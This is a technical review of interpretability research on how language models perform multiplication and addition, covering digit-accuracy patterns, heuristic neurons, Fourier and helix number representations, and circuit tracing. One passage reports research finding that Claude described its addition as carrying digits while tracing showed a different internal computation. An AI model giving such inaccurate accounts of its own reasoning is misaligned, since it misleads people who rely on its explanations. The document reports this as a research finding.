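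Keeping only the tens digits gives 20 × 10 = 200, whose first digit is wrong. With the units unknown, the product could be anywhere from 20 × 10 = 200 to 29 × 19 = 551, so the tens digits narrow the first digit down to 2, 3, 4 or 5.

In 23 × 17 = 391, the tens digit of the answer depends on all four digits of the factors. Replacing any one of them with a zero gives 3 × 17 = 51, 20 × 17 = 340, 23 × 7 = 161 or 23 × 10 = 230. The tens digits of these products are 5, 4, 6 and 3, instead of 9.

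These four numbers are also the partial products of 23 × 17. A model that computed 161 on the way to 391 would use the same three digits that this measure treats as a shortcut. The measure can therefore show which digits of an answer are easy to predict from little information, but it cannot distinguish a shortcut from an intermediate step of long multiplication.

*Faith and Fate* (Dziri, Lu and colleagues, 2023) had already made a similar argument with a cleaner measure: how much knowing a pair of digits from the factors reduces the uncertainty about a digit of the answer. The paper writes every product of two-digit factors with four digits, so 23 × 17 = 391 becomes 0391. The two units digits remove all the uncertainty about the last digit, and the two tens digits remove 79% of it for the first digit. For example, the tens digits of 23 and 17 are enough to determine that the product starts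 with 0. No pair removes more than 11% for either of the middle digits. GPT-3, ChatGPT and GPT-4 got the easily predicted parts of answers right much more often than whole answers.

A model may not have learned a rule even if the rule is easy and reliable. The last digit of 592 × 392 requires only 2 × 2 = 4, but *Language Models Do Hard Arithmetic Tasks Easily and Hardly Do Easy Arithmetic Tasks* found that Llama 2 models got it wrong, though they predicted the first digit correctly and with high confidence. These were pretrained models given two solved examples in the prompt. The U-shaped curve comes from models that had just trained on thousands of multiplications, and it may reflect how that training proceeds rather than how an ordinary pretrained model multiplies.

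Deng and colleagues also trained on two-digit problems and report 73% accuracy on test problems without written steps. Memorisation could explain this score even though they held the test problems back from training, because their 8,100 problems include both orders of each pair of factors, such as 23 × 17 and 17 × 23. They used 80% of the problems for training, so with a random split, about four in five test problems would have had their reversed version in the training set. A model that memorised the training answers and ignored the order of the factors could score about 80%.

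### Would an algorithm fail in the middle too?

Deng and colleagues conclude that models learn increasingly complex mappings from input digits to output digits instead of the algorithm of multiplication. Their main evidence is the U-shaped curve, though they also use a separate test of partial products. The curve is weaker evidence than it seems, because a model that carried out long multiplication imperfectly would also make most of its mistakes in the middle digits.

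If a model multiplying two four-digit numbers gets each digit product wrong 5% of the time, the final digit of its answer is right at least 95% of the time, because that digit depends on only one digit product. The thousands digit depends on four digit products in its own column and six more in the columns to its right, which affect the carry. The chance that all ten are right is 0.95¹⁰, or about 60%. The first digit is more likely to be right than the thousands digit, because an error several columns away rarely changes it. Accuracy by digit position therefore forms a U-shaped curve, even though the model attempts every step of the algorithm.

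The middle digits of the product are harder for mathematical reasons, whatever the method. *Lower Bounds for Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in Hard-Attention Transformers* (2025) finds that small changes to the factors are especially likely to change these digits. In its experiments without a chain of thought, transformers were substantially less accurate on the middle digits, even when they got the digits at the ends exactly right.

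In *Dissecting Multiplication in Transformers*, Qiu, Li and colleagues (2024) changed which columns of the answer were difficult by changing the factors. They trained small one-layer transformers from scratch to multiply five-digit numbers. In one experiment, only the first and last digits of the second factor were nonzero, as in 57,257 × 30,002. The two nonzero partial products, 114,514 and 1,717,710,000, overlap only in the ten-thousands and hundred-thousands columns. Accuracy was 28.6% and 40.2% in those columns, but 96.0% in the thousands column and 85.1% in the millions column. When the second factor had only two digits, the partial products overlapped in five columns, and accuracy there was between 20% and 45%.

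Qiu and colleagues conclude that these models have trouble storing and combining intermediate results. Their experiment fits that explanation well but doesn't rule out learned shortcuts. A digit in an overlapping column also depends on more digits of the factors, so Deng and colleagues would expect errors there too.

A more direct test is to check whether a model that demonstrably uses part of the algorithm learns the middle digits last. Satariyan, Cousin and Biau (2026) provide such a model in *Separators Make Carry Propagation Learnable*. They trained small transformers from scratch on a million four-digit multiplications, without written steps. With a space between digits, the best of three models answered 89% of new problems correctly. A model trained without the spaces reached 1%, and its middle digits never became accurate. Satariyan and colleagues suggest that the space helps by giving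 the model a position where it can prepare the next digit without also having to represent the previous one.

To test whether the successful model used carries, the researchers replaced its activations at the space before the thousands digit with those from another problem. The digit products in the thousands column had the same total in both problems, but the incoming carry was different. For example, a column total of 47 and a carry of 10 make 57, so the digit should be 7. With a carry of 5 they make 52, so the digit should be 2. When the researchers replaced the activations after the fifth of the six layers, the model wrote the digit implied by the other problem's carry in 84% of cases.

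The thousands digit changed as the carry required, which would be difficult to explain if the model used only separate rules linking a few input digits to each output digit. But the experiment does not show whether the state held the carry itself or the column total with the carry already added, how the model computed either, or whether it formed digit products.

In all three training runs, this model also learned the first and last digits before their neighbors, and the two middle digits last. The order in which a model learns the digits is therefore poor evidence that it has no algorithm.

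The mistakes that remained after training are more informative. They were mostly in the two middle digits and almost always off by one, as expected if the carry was slightly wrong. Confusing a digit with its neighbor would produce the same error, because the model represents the digits 0 to 9 in order around a circle. By contrast, Qwen3.5-2B's wrong tens digits differ from the correct ones by an odd number only 7.3% of the time, so at most 7.3% of them are off by one.

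## Do pretrained models multiply with many simple rules?

Several methods could produce the same wrong answers, so some researchers have examined the models' neurons. Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024) argue in *Arithmetic Without Algorithms* that pretrained models do arithmetic with a "bag of heuristics", a large collection of simple rules about the numbers in the problem or the result. For example, a heuristic neuron for the rule that the result lies between 150 and 180 might raise the scores of the numbers in that range. The model answers with the number that has the highest total score. On this account, the model does not carry out an algorithm or look up a stored answer.

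The study covers four pretrained models with no extra training in arithmetic: Llama 3 8B, Llama 3 70B, GPT-J and Pythia-6.9B. The prompt contained only the problem, such as "23 × 17 =", and the model had to give the whole answer in its next token. Llama 3 70B solved 99% of the multiplications, Llama 3 8B 84%, GPT-J 46% and Pythia 27%.

These were mostly small problems. Both factors had to be between 0 and 300, and the answer had to be a single token, which limited it to numbers below about 1,000 for the Llama models and about 520 for the other two. Only 1,490 of the 8,100 pairs of two-digit numbers have a product below 1,000. They include 23 × 17 but not 97 × 89. About a fifth of the multiplications within the Llama limits have 0 or 1 as a factor.

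### Locating the important neurons

Most of the detailed results come from Llama 3 8B, on problems that it answers correctly. Nikankin and colleagues began with activation patching, replacing the output of one attention head or MLP layer at a time. If the replacement in a run on 23 × 17 comes from 12 × 15 = 180, the component's effect is

E = ½ × [(P\*(180) − P(180)) / P(180) + (P(391) − P\*(391)) / P\*(391)]

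where P is a token's probability before the replacement and P\* is its probability afterwards. If 180 rises from 0.01 to 0.03 and 391 falls from 0.8 to 0.4, the effect is ½ × (2 + 1) = 1.5.

Most MLP layers mattered, but only a few attention heads did. Researchers call such a set of components a circuit. To test whether the circuit is enough on its own, Nikankin and colleagues replaced the activations of everything outside it with averages over many problems, then compared the correct answer's score with the highest score of any token. Their measure, faithfulness, is 1 if the correct answer still always has the highest score, and 0 if the circuit does no better than a model with every component's activations replaced by averages.

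| Operation | Attention heads in the circuit | Faithfulness |
|---|---|---|
| Addition | 6 | 0.97 |
| Subtraction | 6 | 0.98 |
| Multiplication | 20 | 0.90 |
| Division | 6 | 0.96 |

Multiplication needs more than three times as many heads as the other operations, and the circuit still explains less of it. Three of the 20 heads serve all four operations. Each copies information about one token (the first number, the operator or the second number) to the equals sign. The paper does not explain what the other 17 do. A faithfulness of 0.90 means that the correct answer's score falls somewhat short of the top score on average, not that the circuit solves 90% of the problems. Another token must therefore score highest at least some of the time.

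Nikankin and colleagues then patched individual neurons at the equals sign. In each of the 16 later layers they examined, the 200 most important neurons, about 1.5% of the layer, were enough for high faithfulness, for a total of 3,200 neurons per operation. The sets for different operations overlap only partly, so a finding about the addition neurons may not hold for the multiplication neurons.

### What the neurons respond to

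For each important neuron, the researchers recorded its activation on every pair of numbers and worked out which number tokens its output favors. They recognized five types of rule:

| Type of rule | The neuron responds when | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Range | a factor or the result lies in an interval | result between 150 and 180 |
| Remainder | a factor or the result leaves a certain remainder | result divisible by 13 |
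| Digit pattern | a factor or the result has certain digits in certain places | second factor below 100 and ending in 1 |
| Identical numbers | the two numbers are equal | 17 × 17 |
| Several results | the result is one of a few unrelated numbers (division only) | 1, 2, 7 or 8 |

The examples for range, remainder and digit pattern come from actual multiplication neurons.

A program then compared every neuron with every rule. Suppose 500 problems have a result between 350 and 450. The program finds the 500 problems on which a neuron is most active and, if at least 300 of them (60%) have a result in that range, labels the neuron with that rule. For rules about the result, the program also takes into account how strongly the neuron's output favors the correct answer. A neuron can get several labels. Nikankin and colleagues labeled 91% of the important neurons for each operation this way, including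 about 2,900 of the 3,200 for multiplication.

The labels are approximate. One multiplication neuron is labeled "between 150 and 180" and "even", but the ten numbers it favors most include 169 and 171, which are odd, and 785, which is far outside the range.

Neuron 9,988 in layer 30 has a clearer pattern. It is labeled for divisibility by 13 in the first factor, the second factor or the result, and its top ten numbers are all multiples of 13: 364, 455, 546, 585, 637, 715, 819, 910, 936 and 975. Because 13 is prime, a product is divisible by 13 only if one of its factors is. The neuron can therefore apply a rule about the result before the model has multiplied anything. For example, 26 is divisible by 13, so 26 × 15 = 390 must be too.

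Such a rule can make up for a poor estimate, as a remainder on division by 9 can. Multiples of 13 that end in 0 are 130 apart (260, 390, 520), so if a model also has the final digit of 26 × 15, its estimate can be off by almost 65 and still be enough to identify 390. The neuron doesn't directly support 391, which is not a multiple of 13.

Neurons that respond to only one factor often pass information to later layers rather than favor particular answers. Nikankin and colleagues call these neurons indirect heuristics, and call neurons that favor plausible results direct heuristics.

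### How weak rules could add up to 391

In this hypothetical example, four neurons respond to the problem 23 × 17, and each adds 2 points to the score of every number that satisfies its rule.

| Rule | 391 | 401 | 396 | 741 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Result between 350 and 450 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| Result ends in 1 | 2 | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| Result leaves remainder 1 when divided by 5 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Result leaves remainder 6 when divided by 7 | 2 | 0 | 0 | 2 |
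| Total | 8 | 6 | 4 | 6 |

391 has the highest total. Without the rule about 7, it would tie with the nine other numbers from 351 to 441 that end in 1. The rule about 5 excludes none of these, because every number that ends in 1 satisfies it. It still adds to their totals, which would help if the neuron for the final digit responded only weakly.

A model converts scores into probabilities exponentially, so a lead of 2 points makes 391 about e² = 7.4 times as likely as 401. That lead is too small for a confident answer, because 24 numbers below 1,000 tie for second place and together they are more than three times as likely as 391. With three neurons for each rule, the lead grows to 6 points, and 391 becomes about 400 times as likely as each of those 24 numbers. A bag of rules therefore benefits from having many neurons that do nearly the same thing.

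### Removing the matching neurons

If these rules produce the answers, removing the neurons for one rule should mainly reduce accuracy on problems that satisfy that rule. Nikankin and colleagues tested this by setting all the neurons labeled with a given rule to zero. They compared 100 problems that satisfied the rule with 100 that did not. Accuracy on the problems that satisfied the rule fell by an average of 29 points from about 95%, a larger drop than on the others.

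Most answers stayed correct, and the researchers give two reasons: some neurons don't respond to problems that satisfy their rule, and each problem activates several kinds of rule, so the others can make up for the loss of one.

They also ran the experiment in reverse, starting from a problem and removing neurons for many rules at once. For 23 × 17, this would mean finding the rules that fit 23, 17 or 391 and removing the neurons that best match those rules. Accuracy fell much further than when they removed the same number of neurons whose labels did not fit the problem. The labels therefore predict which neurons a problem depends on, and this is good evidence that they describe something the model uses.

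The size of the effect for multiplication is unclear because the paper gives these results for the four operations together. Multiplication has the largest and least faithful circuit of the four, so the average may not represent it well.

Du, Zheng and colleagues (2025) report a more exact experiment on addition in *Fine-Grained Manipulation of Arithmetic Neurons*. They identified the 320 most important neurons for addition in Llama 3 8B. Setting them to zero cut accuracy from 92.0% to 0.3%, while removing 320 random neurons had no effect. They then tried to change the final digit of the answer to one they chose. They set the 50 neurons most important for the original digit to zero and gave the 50 most important for the new digit their average activations for that digit. This worked 81.4% of the time.

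For multiplication, Nikankin and colleagues removed neurons but did not use them to steer the model to a chosen product.

### How the rules develop and why they fail

To check whether a model replaces one method with another during training, Nikankin and colleagues examined saved copies of Pythia-6.9B from step 23,000 to step 143,000, the end of training. The heuristic neurons of the finished model appeared gradually. At each stage, those that survived to the end accounted for an average of 79% of the heuristic neurons' total contribution to performance. Removing just 25 matching neurons per layer brought accuracy close to zero in every copy. Nikankin and colleagues conclude that a separate, algorithmic mechanism is unlikely.

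This is weak evidence about multiplication. Pythia solves only 27% of the multiplications even after training, and about a third of the problems within its limits have 0 or 1 as a factor, so a model that could solve only those would score higher. The analysis also starts at the earliest copy with good arithmetic performance, so it cannot show how the model first learned to calculate.

To explain the remaining errors, Nikankin and colleagues compared 50 problems that Llama 3 8B got right with 50 that it got wrong. The problems it got wrong had more matching neurons on average, contrary to their suspicion that the model lacked rules for difficult problems. But those neurons gave slightly less total support to the correct answer than on the problems it got right. This comes close to restating that the model was wrong, since the correct answer must have scored too low to be chosen, and it doesn't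 explain why the support was weaker.

Du and colleagues also corrected 213 of 388 wrong final digits by adjusting the relevant neurons. But the same technique can make most correct digits wrong, so these corrections are weak evidence of what caused the original errors.

If a model multiplies with a bag of rules, its wrong answers should also satisfy many of the rules that the correct answer satisfies. The rules that Nikankin and colleagues searched for include remainders on division by 4. Together with the final digit, this remainder determines whether the tens digit is odd or even. For example, 391 leaves a remainder of 3, and a number ending in 1 leaves 3 only if its tens digit is odd. A model with reliable neurons for both rules should therefore usually get the parity of the tens digit right, even when it gets the digit itself wrong. Llama 3.2 3B showed no such tendency in the errors that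 Bolton and colleagues collected. But that is a different Llama model, and most products of two-digit numbers are above 999, so it has to write them as more than one token.

### The same problems in symbols, words and code

All of these neurons were found in experiments that used bare symbols. If a model used different neurons for "23 × 17 =" and for a story about 23 boxes of 17 apples, the findings would apply only to problems written in symbols. *Are Arithmetic Heuristic Neurons Form-Invariant?* (Naganna, Sijan and Kalita, 2026) compared symbols, Python code and word problems in three pretrained Llama models. The answers again had to fit in one token, which left 2,520 multiplications.

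| Model | Symbols | Python code | Word problems |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 75.4% | 96.9% | 65.3% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 65.0% | 90.3% | 49.0% |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 21.0% | 73.3% | 48.2% |

The smallest model solves nearly three quarters of the problems when they are written as code but only a fifth when they are written as symbols, so it must be able to find many products that it misses with the bare prompt. A low score on bare prompts is therefore weaker evidence against a stored table than it might seem, because the model may have stored answers that it fails to retrieve.

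Naganna and colleagues identified the important neurons separately for each format. In each layer, they used a fast approximation to select 2,000 candidates, then patched each one individually and kept the top 200. For multiplication in Llama 3 8B, 733 neurons were important in all three formats. If each format's set had 3,200 neurons, as this procedure implies, the shared neurons make up 23% of each set. Three random sets of that size would share about one neuron on average.

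The shared neurons also affect the answer. Removing them reduced faithfulness quickly, while removing the same number of random neurons had little effect. Keeping only the shared neurons in the later MLP layers recovered most of the model's performance, but multiplication required more of them than addition.

The researchers then took multiplications that Llama 3 8B solved when they were written as code or word problems but got wrong when they were written in symbols. They copied the activations of the shared neurons from the successful run into the failed one, which fixed 80–85% of the failures. Copying the activations of random neurons fixed almost none. Naganna and colleagues conclude that the failures come mostly from different activations in the same circuit, rather than from separate circuits for each format.

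That conclusion is reasonable, but the experiment shows little about how the model multiplies. The copied activations come from later layers of a successful run and may already contain the answer. A model that had added 161 and 230, or looked up 391 in a table, could pass the same test if its result ended up in these neurons.

It is also less clear that the shared neurons apply the same rules in every format. All 733 received labels, but only 20.1% had exactly the same rule types in all three formats. Randomly reassigning the labels would give 2.4%. On a scale from 0 to 1, the average overlap between a neuron's rule types in two formats was 0.76, compared with 0.57 by chance. The chance overlap is probably high because many multiplication neurons have several labels.

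### Could the rules be parts of a procedure?

The 91% figure depends on how many rules the program could choose from. The program tested remainders for eleven divisors, which makes 83 possible remainders for each factor and 83 for the result. It also tested many ranges and digit patterns. With so many candidates, some matches are likely to be loose or accidental. The paper does not report how many unimportant neurons would get a label.

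When Du and colleagues applied the same matching method with a shorter list of rules, covering only single digits of the result, it labeled just 66 of their 320 addition neurons. Yet a linear classifier using all 320 neurons together identified those digits with over 90% accuracy. Much of the information about the digits must therefore be in neurons that do not individually match a simple digit rule.

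Some important neurons don't fit any of the rules, even those on the long list. One multiplication neuron in layer 27 most strongly favors 270, 409, 257, 454 and 451, which have no obvious pattern. Nikankin and colleagues acknowledge that their categories depend on what people can recognize.

The list also contains no rules about intermediate products, which is a more serious limitation for the question of decomposition. Every rule concerns a factor or the final result, so no neuron could get a label such as "the first factor times the units digit of the second is about 160". If a neuron responded to 23 × 7 = 161, the program would either leave it unlabeled or give it the label of another rule that happened to fit. A neuron that detects when the product of the units digits ends in 1, as in 3 × 7, would get the label "result ends in 1", because the two rules apply to exactly the same problems.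 The study could therefore have found heuristic neurons even if the model also computes partial products.

Many of the rules about results would also be useful to a model that calculates in some other way. Suppose earlier layers multiply the digits and add the products. The model would still have to turn the result into the token 391, and neurons for "ends in 1" and "between 350 and 450" could do that. Removing them would ruin the answer in this model too. Nikankin and colleagues found partial evidence against this possibility, since they could not accurately recover the answer with a linear probe before the layers that contain these neurons. But earlier layers could still hold partial results, or the calculation could run through the heuristic neurons themselves.

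The indirect heuristics make such a calculation easier to imagine because they pass information about the factors to later neurons, so the heuristics are at least partly ordered. Baeumel and colleagues, who studied addition and subtraction, argue that models use structured circuits for individual digits and not only heuristics.

Limiting the size of the answers may also have made simple rules look more sufficient than they are. For 23 × 17 = 391, the answer is a single token, and a rule about the final digits (3 × 7 = 21) helps the model choose it. For 89 × 67 = 5,963, Llama 3 has to write 596 first and then 3. The 6 at the end of 596 is the tens digit of the product, which depends on all four digits of the factors. The final-digit rule (9 × 7 = 63) gives only the 3, so the model needs another way to choose between 595, 596 and 597.

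## Does the way models add numbers also explain how they multiply?

Researchers know much more about how language models add than about how they multiply. Addition is easier to study because the sum of two two-digit numbers fits in one token in many models, and even older models get most of these sums right. If models multiplied in the same way, the findings on addition might explain how Llama 3 chooses among 595, 596 and 597 for 89 × 67, which the simple rules don't determine.

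### Two paths to 36 + 59

In 2025, researchers at Anthropic traced how its model Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59 without writing out any steps. Their method, described in the companion paper *Circuit Tracing*, uses a replacement model, in which the MLPs are replaced by a more interpretable component trained to approximate them. The units of this component, called features, often respond to patterns that a person can recognize. To find out what each feature does when the model adds, the researchers recorded its activity on all 10,000 sums of two numbers from 0 to 99.

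Researchers found that a model adds 36 and 59 along two parallel paths. On one, features for numbers near 36 and near 60 lead to a feature for sums near 92. On the other, a feature that responds when one number ends in 6 and the other in 9 leads to a feature for sums that end in 5. Together the paths give 95, the number nearest 92 that ends in 5. The feature for 6 and 9 works like one entry in a memorised table of single-digit sums.

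The same feature is active in texts that have no plus sign. In one list of references, the model has to predict the year in which volume 36 of a journal appeared. The journal started in 1960, so the year is 1959 + 36 = 1995. When the researchers replaced the feature for 6 and 9 with the one for 9 and 9, the model predicted 1998 instead. The last digit became 8, as in 9 + 9 = 18, which is good evidence that the model uses these features as an addition table.

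The researchers also asked Claude how it got 95. It answered that it added the ones to get 15, carried the 1 and added the tens. But when they traced the answer in this conversation, they found the same two paths as before. Their explanation is that a model learns to describe arithmetic by imitating the explanations in its training text, and learns to do arithmetic by a separate process. A model's claim that it multiplied 23 by 7 and by 10 in its head is therefore very weak evidence that it did.

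The half of this method that looks up the last digit would work just as well for multiplication. A table of single-digit products is no larger than a table of single-digit sums, so a feature for the final digits 3 and 7 could supply the final 1 in 17 × 23 = 391.

The path for size would not work as well for multiplication. If the model's internal value for each number is 1 too high, the sum is only 2 too high, which is close enough to find the right number with a given final digit. But the same error turns 23 × 17 = 391 into 24 × 18 = 432, which is 41 too high, and 97 × 89 = 8,633 into 98 × 90 = 8,820, which is 187 too high. The error in a product grows with the factors, but the estimate still has to be within about 5 of the right answer.

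The study includes a small multiplication, (4 + 5) × 3, which Claude completes with 27. The features for 4 + 5 push the model towards answering 9, but when the expression has further steps, they also activate later features that use the 9 to work out the answer. Claude can therefore calculate a number internally and use it in another calculation, as decomposition requires. However, the multiplication is only 9 × 3, which the model could have memorized.

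### Numbers on circles

The last digit repeats every ten numbers as you count, so a network can represent it as a position on a dial with ten positions, where 23 is at 3, 17 is at 7 and 391 is at 1. A dial with two positions shows whether a number is odd or even, and a dial with a hundred shows its last two digits. On a dial with T positions, a number a has the coordinates cos(2πa/T) and sin(2πa/T), which are its Fourier features with period T.

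In *Pre-trained Large Language Models Use Fourier Features to Compute Addition*, Zhou, Fu and colleagues (2024) looked for such features in GPT-2-XL, an older model with 1.5 billion parameters. They fine-tuned it to add numbers up to 260, after which it solved 99.74% of new problems. They then measured how much each layer raised or lowered the score of every possible answer, from 0 to 520.

For 15 + 93 = 108, one MLP layer raised the scores of all the even numbers, and one attention layer raised the scores of numbers that leave the same remainders as 108 when divided by 5 and 10. Many of the MLP layers also gave higher scores to numbers close to 108. The even-number and remainder patterns repeat quickly along the number line, with periods such as 2, 5 and 10, while the pattern favoring numbers near 108 changes slowly.

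To test whether the model needed these patterns, Zhou and colleagues filtered them out of the layers' outputs:

| Layers filtered | Accuracy without slow patterns | Accuracy without fast patterns |
|---|---|---|
| Attention and MLPs | 5.9% | 27.1% |
| Attention only | 99.1% | 78.4% |
| MLPs only | 35.9% | 98.1% |

The errors also fit this interpretation. Without the slow patterns in the MLPs, the model's answers were off by amounts such as 10, 50 or 100 but still ended in the correct digit. Without the fast patterns in the attention layers, they were off by less than 6. The model was combining a rough estimate of the answer's size with exact remainders, as Claude does.

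The dials come from ordinary pretraining. When Zhou and colleagues trained GPT-2-XL on the same sums from scratch, it developed no fast patterns and reached 94.44% accuracy, with wrong answers often off by one. The much smaller GPT-2 reached only 53.95% from scratch, but 100% when it started with a pretrained model's number representations. A pretrained model that multiplies 23 by 17 therefore probably has these dials, though it may not use them.

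Zhou and colleagues also fine-tuned GPT-2-XL on multiplication problems with products up to 10,000, a range that covers every product of two two-digit numbers. The model answered 74.58% of held-out problems correctly. Its scores for possible answers were again periodic, with strong patterns at periods of about 2, 2.5, 3.3, 5 and 10. But the paper reports no filtering test for multiplication, so it does not show that the model needed these patterns.

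Even if it did need them, they would reveal little about the method. A periodic pattern in the scores shows that the model favors numbers with a certain final digit. For 23 × 17, it could have found that digit by looking up 3 × 7, by adding 161 and 230 or by recalling 391. GPT-2-XL also has single tokens only for numbers up to 520, so it has to write most of these products in several pieces, and the description of the test does not specify which piece the scores are for.

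### A separate dial for each digit

When models add long lists of numbers, their wrong answers are often far from the correct sum but differ from it in only one digit. Levy and Geva (2024), in *Language Models Encode Numbers Using Digit Representations in Base 10*, had Llama 3 8B add seven numbers and found that most errors were multiples of 10 or 100. They took this as a sign that the model represents each digit separately.

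To check, they trained probes that turn the activations for a number into positions on several dials, one for each digit. On numbers not used in training, the probes recovered every digit 91% of the time in Llama 3 8B and 92% in Mistral 7B, averaged over all but the earliest layers. Probes for digits in other number bases rarely exceeded 20%, and probes that used a single dial for the whole number succeeded less than 1% of the time. The Llama result is surprising because the model receives a number such as 375 as a single token, not as separate digits.

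To test whether the dials affect the answer, Levy and Geva gave Llama problems such as "375 + 0 =" and reversed the position on one digit's dial in an early layer. This should change the digit by 5, so reversing the tens dial should turn 375 into 325. They had to strengthen the reversed signal considerably, using the largest factor at which the model still answered with a number. The model gave exactly the intended number 15% of the time for the hundreds and units digits and 10% for the tens, and it came close in about half of cases. A random number would be correct 0.1% of the time. The dials clearly influence the answer, but the low success rate suggests that the model also stores the number in some other form.

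Levy and Geva did not test multiplication, and adding 0 requires hardly any arithmetic. Their result concerns the inputs to a calculation. A model would need separate codes for the 2, 3, 1 and 7 in 23 × 17 to form digit products, but the shortcut based on size and final digit could use them too.

### The helix

Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025), in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, combine the dials with a straight line. They describe a number *a* by nine quantities: *a* itself and its two coordinates on each of four dials, with periods 2, 5, 10 and 100. As *a* increases, the point moves along the line while going round the dials, so they call the shape a helix. They studied GPT-J, Pythia-6.9B and Llama 3.1 8B, without further training, on sums of two numbers from 0 to 99.

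Their causal test measures how much of the information that the model uses is in the helix. For example, GPT-J runs on 41 + 17, and the researchers replace its activations at the 41 with the helix for 23. If the helix contains what the model needs, the score of 40, the answer to 23 + 17, should rise as much as it does when they copy in the real activations for 23. They compared the helix with three other descriptions and repeated the test with other tasks, including multiplication by 1.5. The table gives each description's best effect as a share of the best effect of the real activations:

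| Description of the number | a + b | a × 1.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Helix | 86% | 66% |
| The four dials without the line | 82% | 62% |
| Powers of a (a, a², a³ and so on) | 37% | 62% |
| The nine directions in which the activations vary most | 74% | 85% |

The helix is the best description for addition, but for multiplication by 1.5 it does worse than nine directions chosen without any theory about numbers. The dials do no better than powers of a, which have no cycles. Kantamneni and Tegmark conclude that number representations may have structure that the helix does not capture. They claim only that the helix is causally relevant for multiplication, not that it explains how models multiply.

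This is also a very limited test of multiplication. Only one number, a, varies, and it is always even and below 100, so there are 50 problems. The model could store the 50 answers or add half of a to a, but neither method would help with a problem like 23 × 17.

Kantamneni and Tegmark also propose how GPT-J uses the helix to add. Attention heads, mostly in layers 9 to 14, copy the helices for both numbers to the last position. MLPs in layers 14 to 18 combine them into a helix for the sum, and later MLPs turn this into an answer. They call this the Clock algorithm, after earlier work on small networks, because it amounts to turning a hand on a dial. For 36 + 59, the hand starts at 6 and moves 9 places, ending at 5.

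The evidence for an intermediate helix representing the sum is good. At some layers, this helix reproduces the effect of the last position's activations better than the 27 directions in which those activations vary most. But the researchers could not isolate the step that combines the two numbers. They suggest that the MLPs use trigonometric identities such as cos(x + y) = cos x cos y − sin x sin y. The helix for the sum also had less influence in Llama 3.1 8B than in the other two models.

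### Why turning a dial does not multiply

This example is a mathematical illustration, not a mechanism that researchers have observed in a model. On a dial with ten positions, one for each possible last digit, each step is 36 degrees, so 23 is at 108 degrees and 17 is at 252. Adding the angles gives 360 degrees, which is a full turn back to 0, the last digit of 23 + 17 = 40. The product, 391, ends in 1, so its hand should be at 36 degrees. To get there from 0, the model would have to turn the hand by 108 degrees seven times, which is 756 degrees, or two full turns plus 36 degrees. In multiplication, the second number therefore has to determine how many times to turn the hand, instead of how far to turn it as in addition.

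Complex numbers make the difference precise. The point at position a on the dial is exp(2πi·a/10), and multiplying two such points adds their angles:

exp(2πi(a + b)/10) = exp(2πi·a/10) × exp(2πi·b/10)

One factor depends only on a and the other only on b, so a network can compute each factor separately and combine them with one multiplication.

The corresponding expression for products, exp(2πi·ab/10), has no such factorization. Its values form a 10 × 10 table with a row for each final digit of a and a column for each final digit of b. The rank of the table measures how far the expression is from factoring. It is the smallest number of terms, each a function of a times a function of b, that add up to the table. The table for addition has rank 1.

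To find the rank for multiplication, take the rows for two digits a and c, multiply each entry in the first by the complex conjugate of the entry below or above it in the second, and add the results:

Σ exp(2πi(a − c)b/10), summed over b = 0, 1, …, 9

The sum is 10 if a = c. Otherwise the terms are evenly spaced around the circle and cancel to 0. The ten rows are therefore perpendicular to one another, so none is a combination of the others, and the rank is 10.

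Ten terms are enough, because the table has only ten rows. One way to write them is as a lookup table, with a separate rule for each final digit of the first factor, such as "if a ends in 3, use the row for 3". Fewer terms would approximate the table poorly because all ten are equally important, and even the best five-term approximation leaves out half of the table's total squared size.

Networks work with real numbers, so they would have to calculate the cosine and sine separately. That makes the contrast less extreme, with four terms for addition (two each for the cosine and sine) and ten for multiplication (six for the cosine and four for the sine).

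The difference is much greater for the last two digits. On a dial with a hundred positions, addition still needs only one complex term, whereas the multiplication table has rank 100. The addition result includes any carry from the units to the tens, so 36 + 59 gives 95 directly. A model could easily memorise the hundred single-digit products, but finding the product's tens digit requires a much larger table or a calculation that combines smaller results.

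Multiplication can be turned into addition, but each way of doing it has limits. One way uses the last digits of the powers of 3, which run 1, 3, 9, 7 and then repeat. If a dial shows these digits in that order at positions 0 to 3, multiplying two numbers adds the positions of their last digits. For 23 × 17, the 3 is at position 1 and the 7 is at position 3. These add to 4, which is a full turn back to position 0. The digit there is 1, which is the last digit of the product, 391. But this works only if both factors end in 1, 3, 7 or 9, and the dials that researchers have found in models show the digits in their usual order.

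Logarithms turn multiplication into addition for all positive numbers. The base-10 logarithms of 23 and 17 are about 1.362 and 1.230, which add up to 2.592, the logarithm of 391. The sum gives the product's approximate size, but getting its digits right requires very precise logarithms. To get within 5 of the right answer, the sum must be accurate to about 0.0055 for 23 × 17 and 0.00025 for 97 × 89. The linear part of Kantamneni and Tegmark's helix is also proportional to the number itself, not its logarithm.

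A model could also use its usual addition method for part of a multiplication. If it formed the partial products 161 and 230 internally, it would still have to add them, and it might do so with dials. The study of addition would then explain the last step of decomposition but not how the model got the partial products. None of these experiments tests this, because the prompt always contains the numbers to be added.

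### Neurons for individual digits

To study how neurons calculate the digits of a sum, Baeumel and colleagues gave four pretrained models 1,000 additions and 1,000 subtractions of three-digit numbers, all without carries. They scored every MLP neuron on how well its activation separates problems by the digits in one column. For example, 157 + 431, 237 + 361 and 767 + 211 all have 7 + 1 in the units column. A neuron that responds similarly to these three, and differently to problems with other units digits, gets a high score for the units.

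The groups for the units, tens and hundreds each contained the neurons that scored above a threshold. In Llama 3 8B, about 60% of the MLP neurons in each relevant layer belonged to at least one addition group, whereas Nikankin and colleagues needed only 1.5% of a layer's neurons to reproduce the model's answers.

The researchers then replaced one group's activations with those from another problem, as in the swap that turned the answer to 347 + 231 from 578 into 573. The table shows how often only the intended digit changed to its value in the other problem's result, using the threshold that worked best for each group:

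| Model and operation | Units | Tens | Hundreds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B, addition | 51% | 33% | 68.5% |
| Llama 3 8B, subtraction | 49% | 19.5% | 51% |
| Llama 3 70B, addition | 24% | 15% | 33.5% |
| Llama 3 70B, subtraction | 20.5% | 7.5% | 10.5% |
| OLMo 2 7B, addition | 44% | 54% | 51.5% |
| OLMo 2 7B, subtraction | 64% | 53% | 54.5% |

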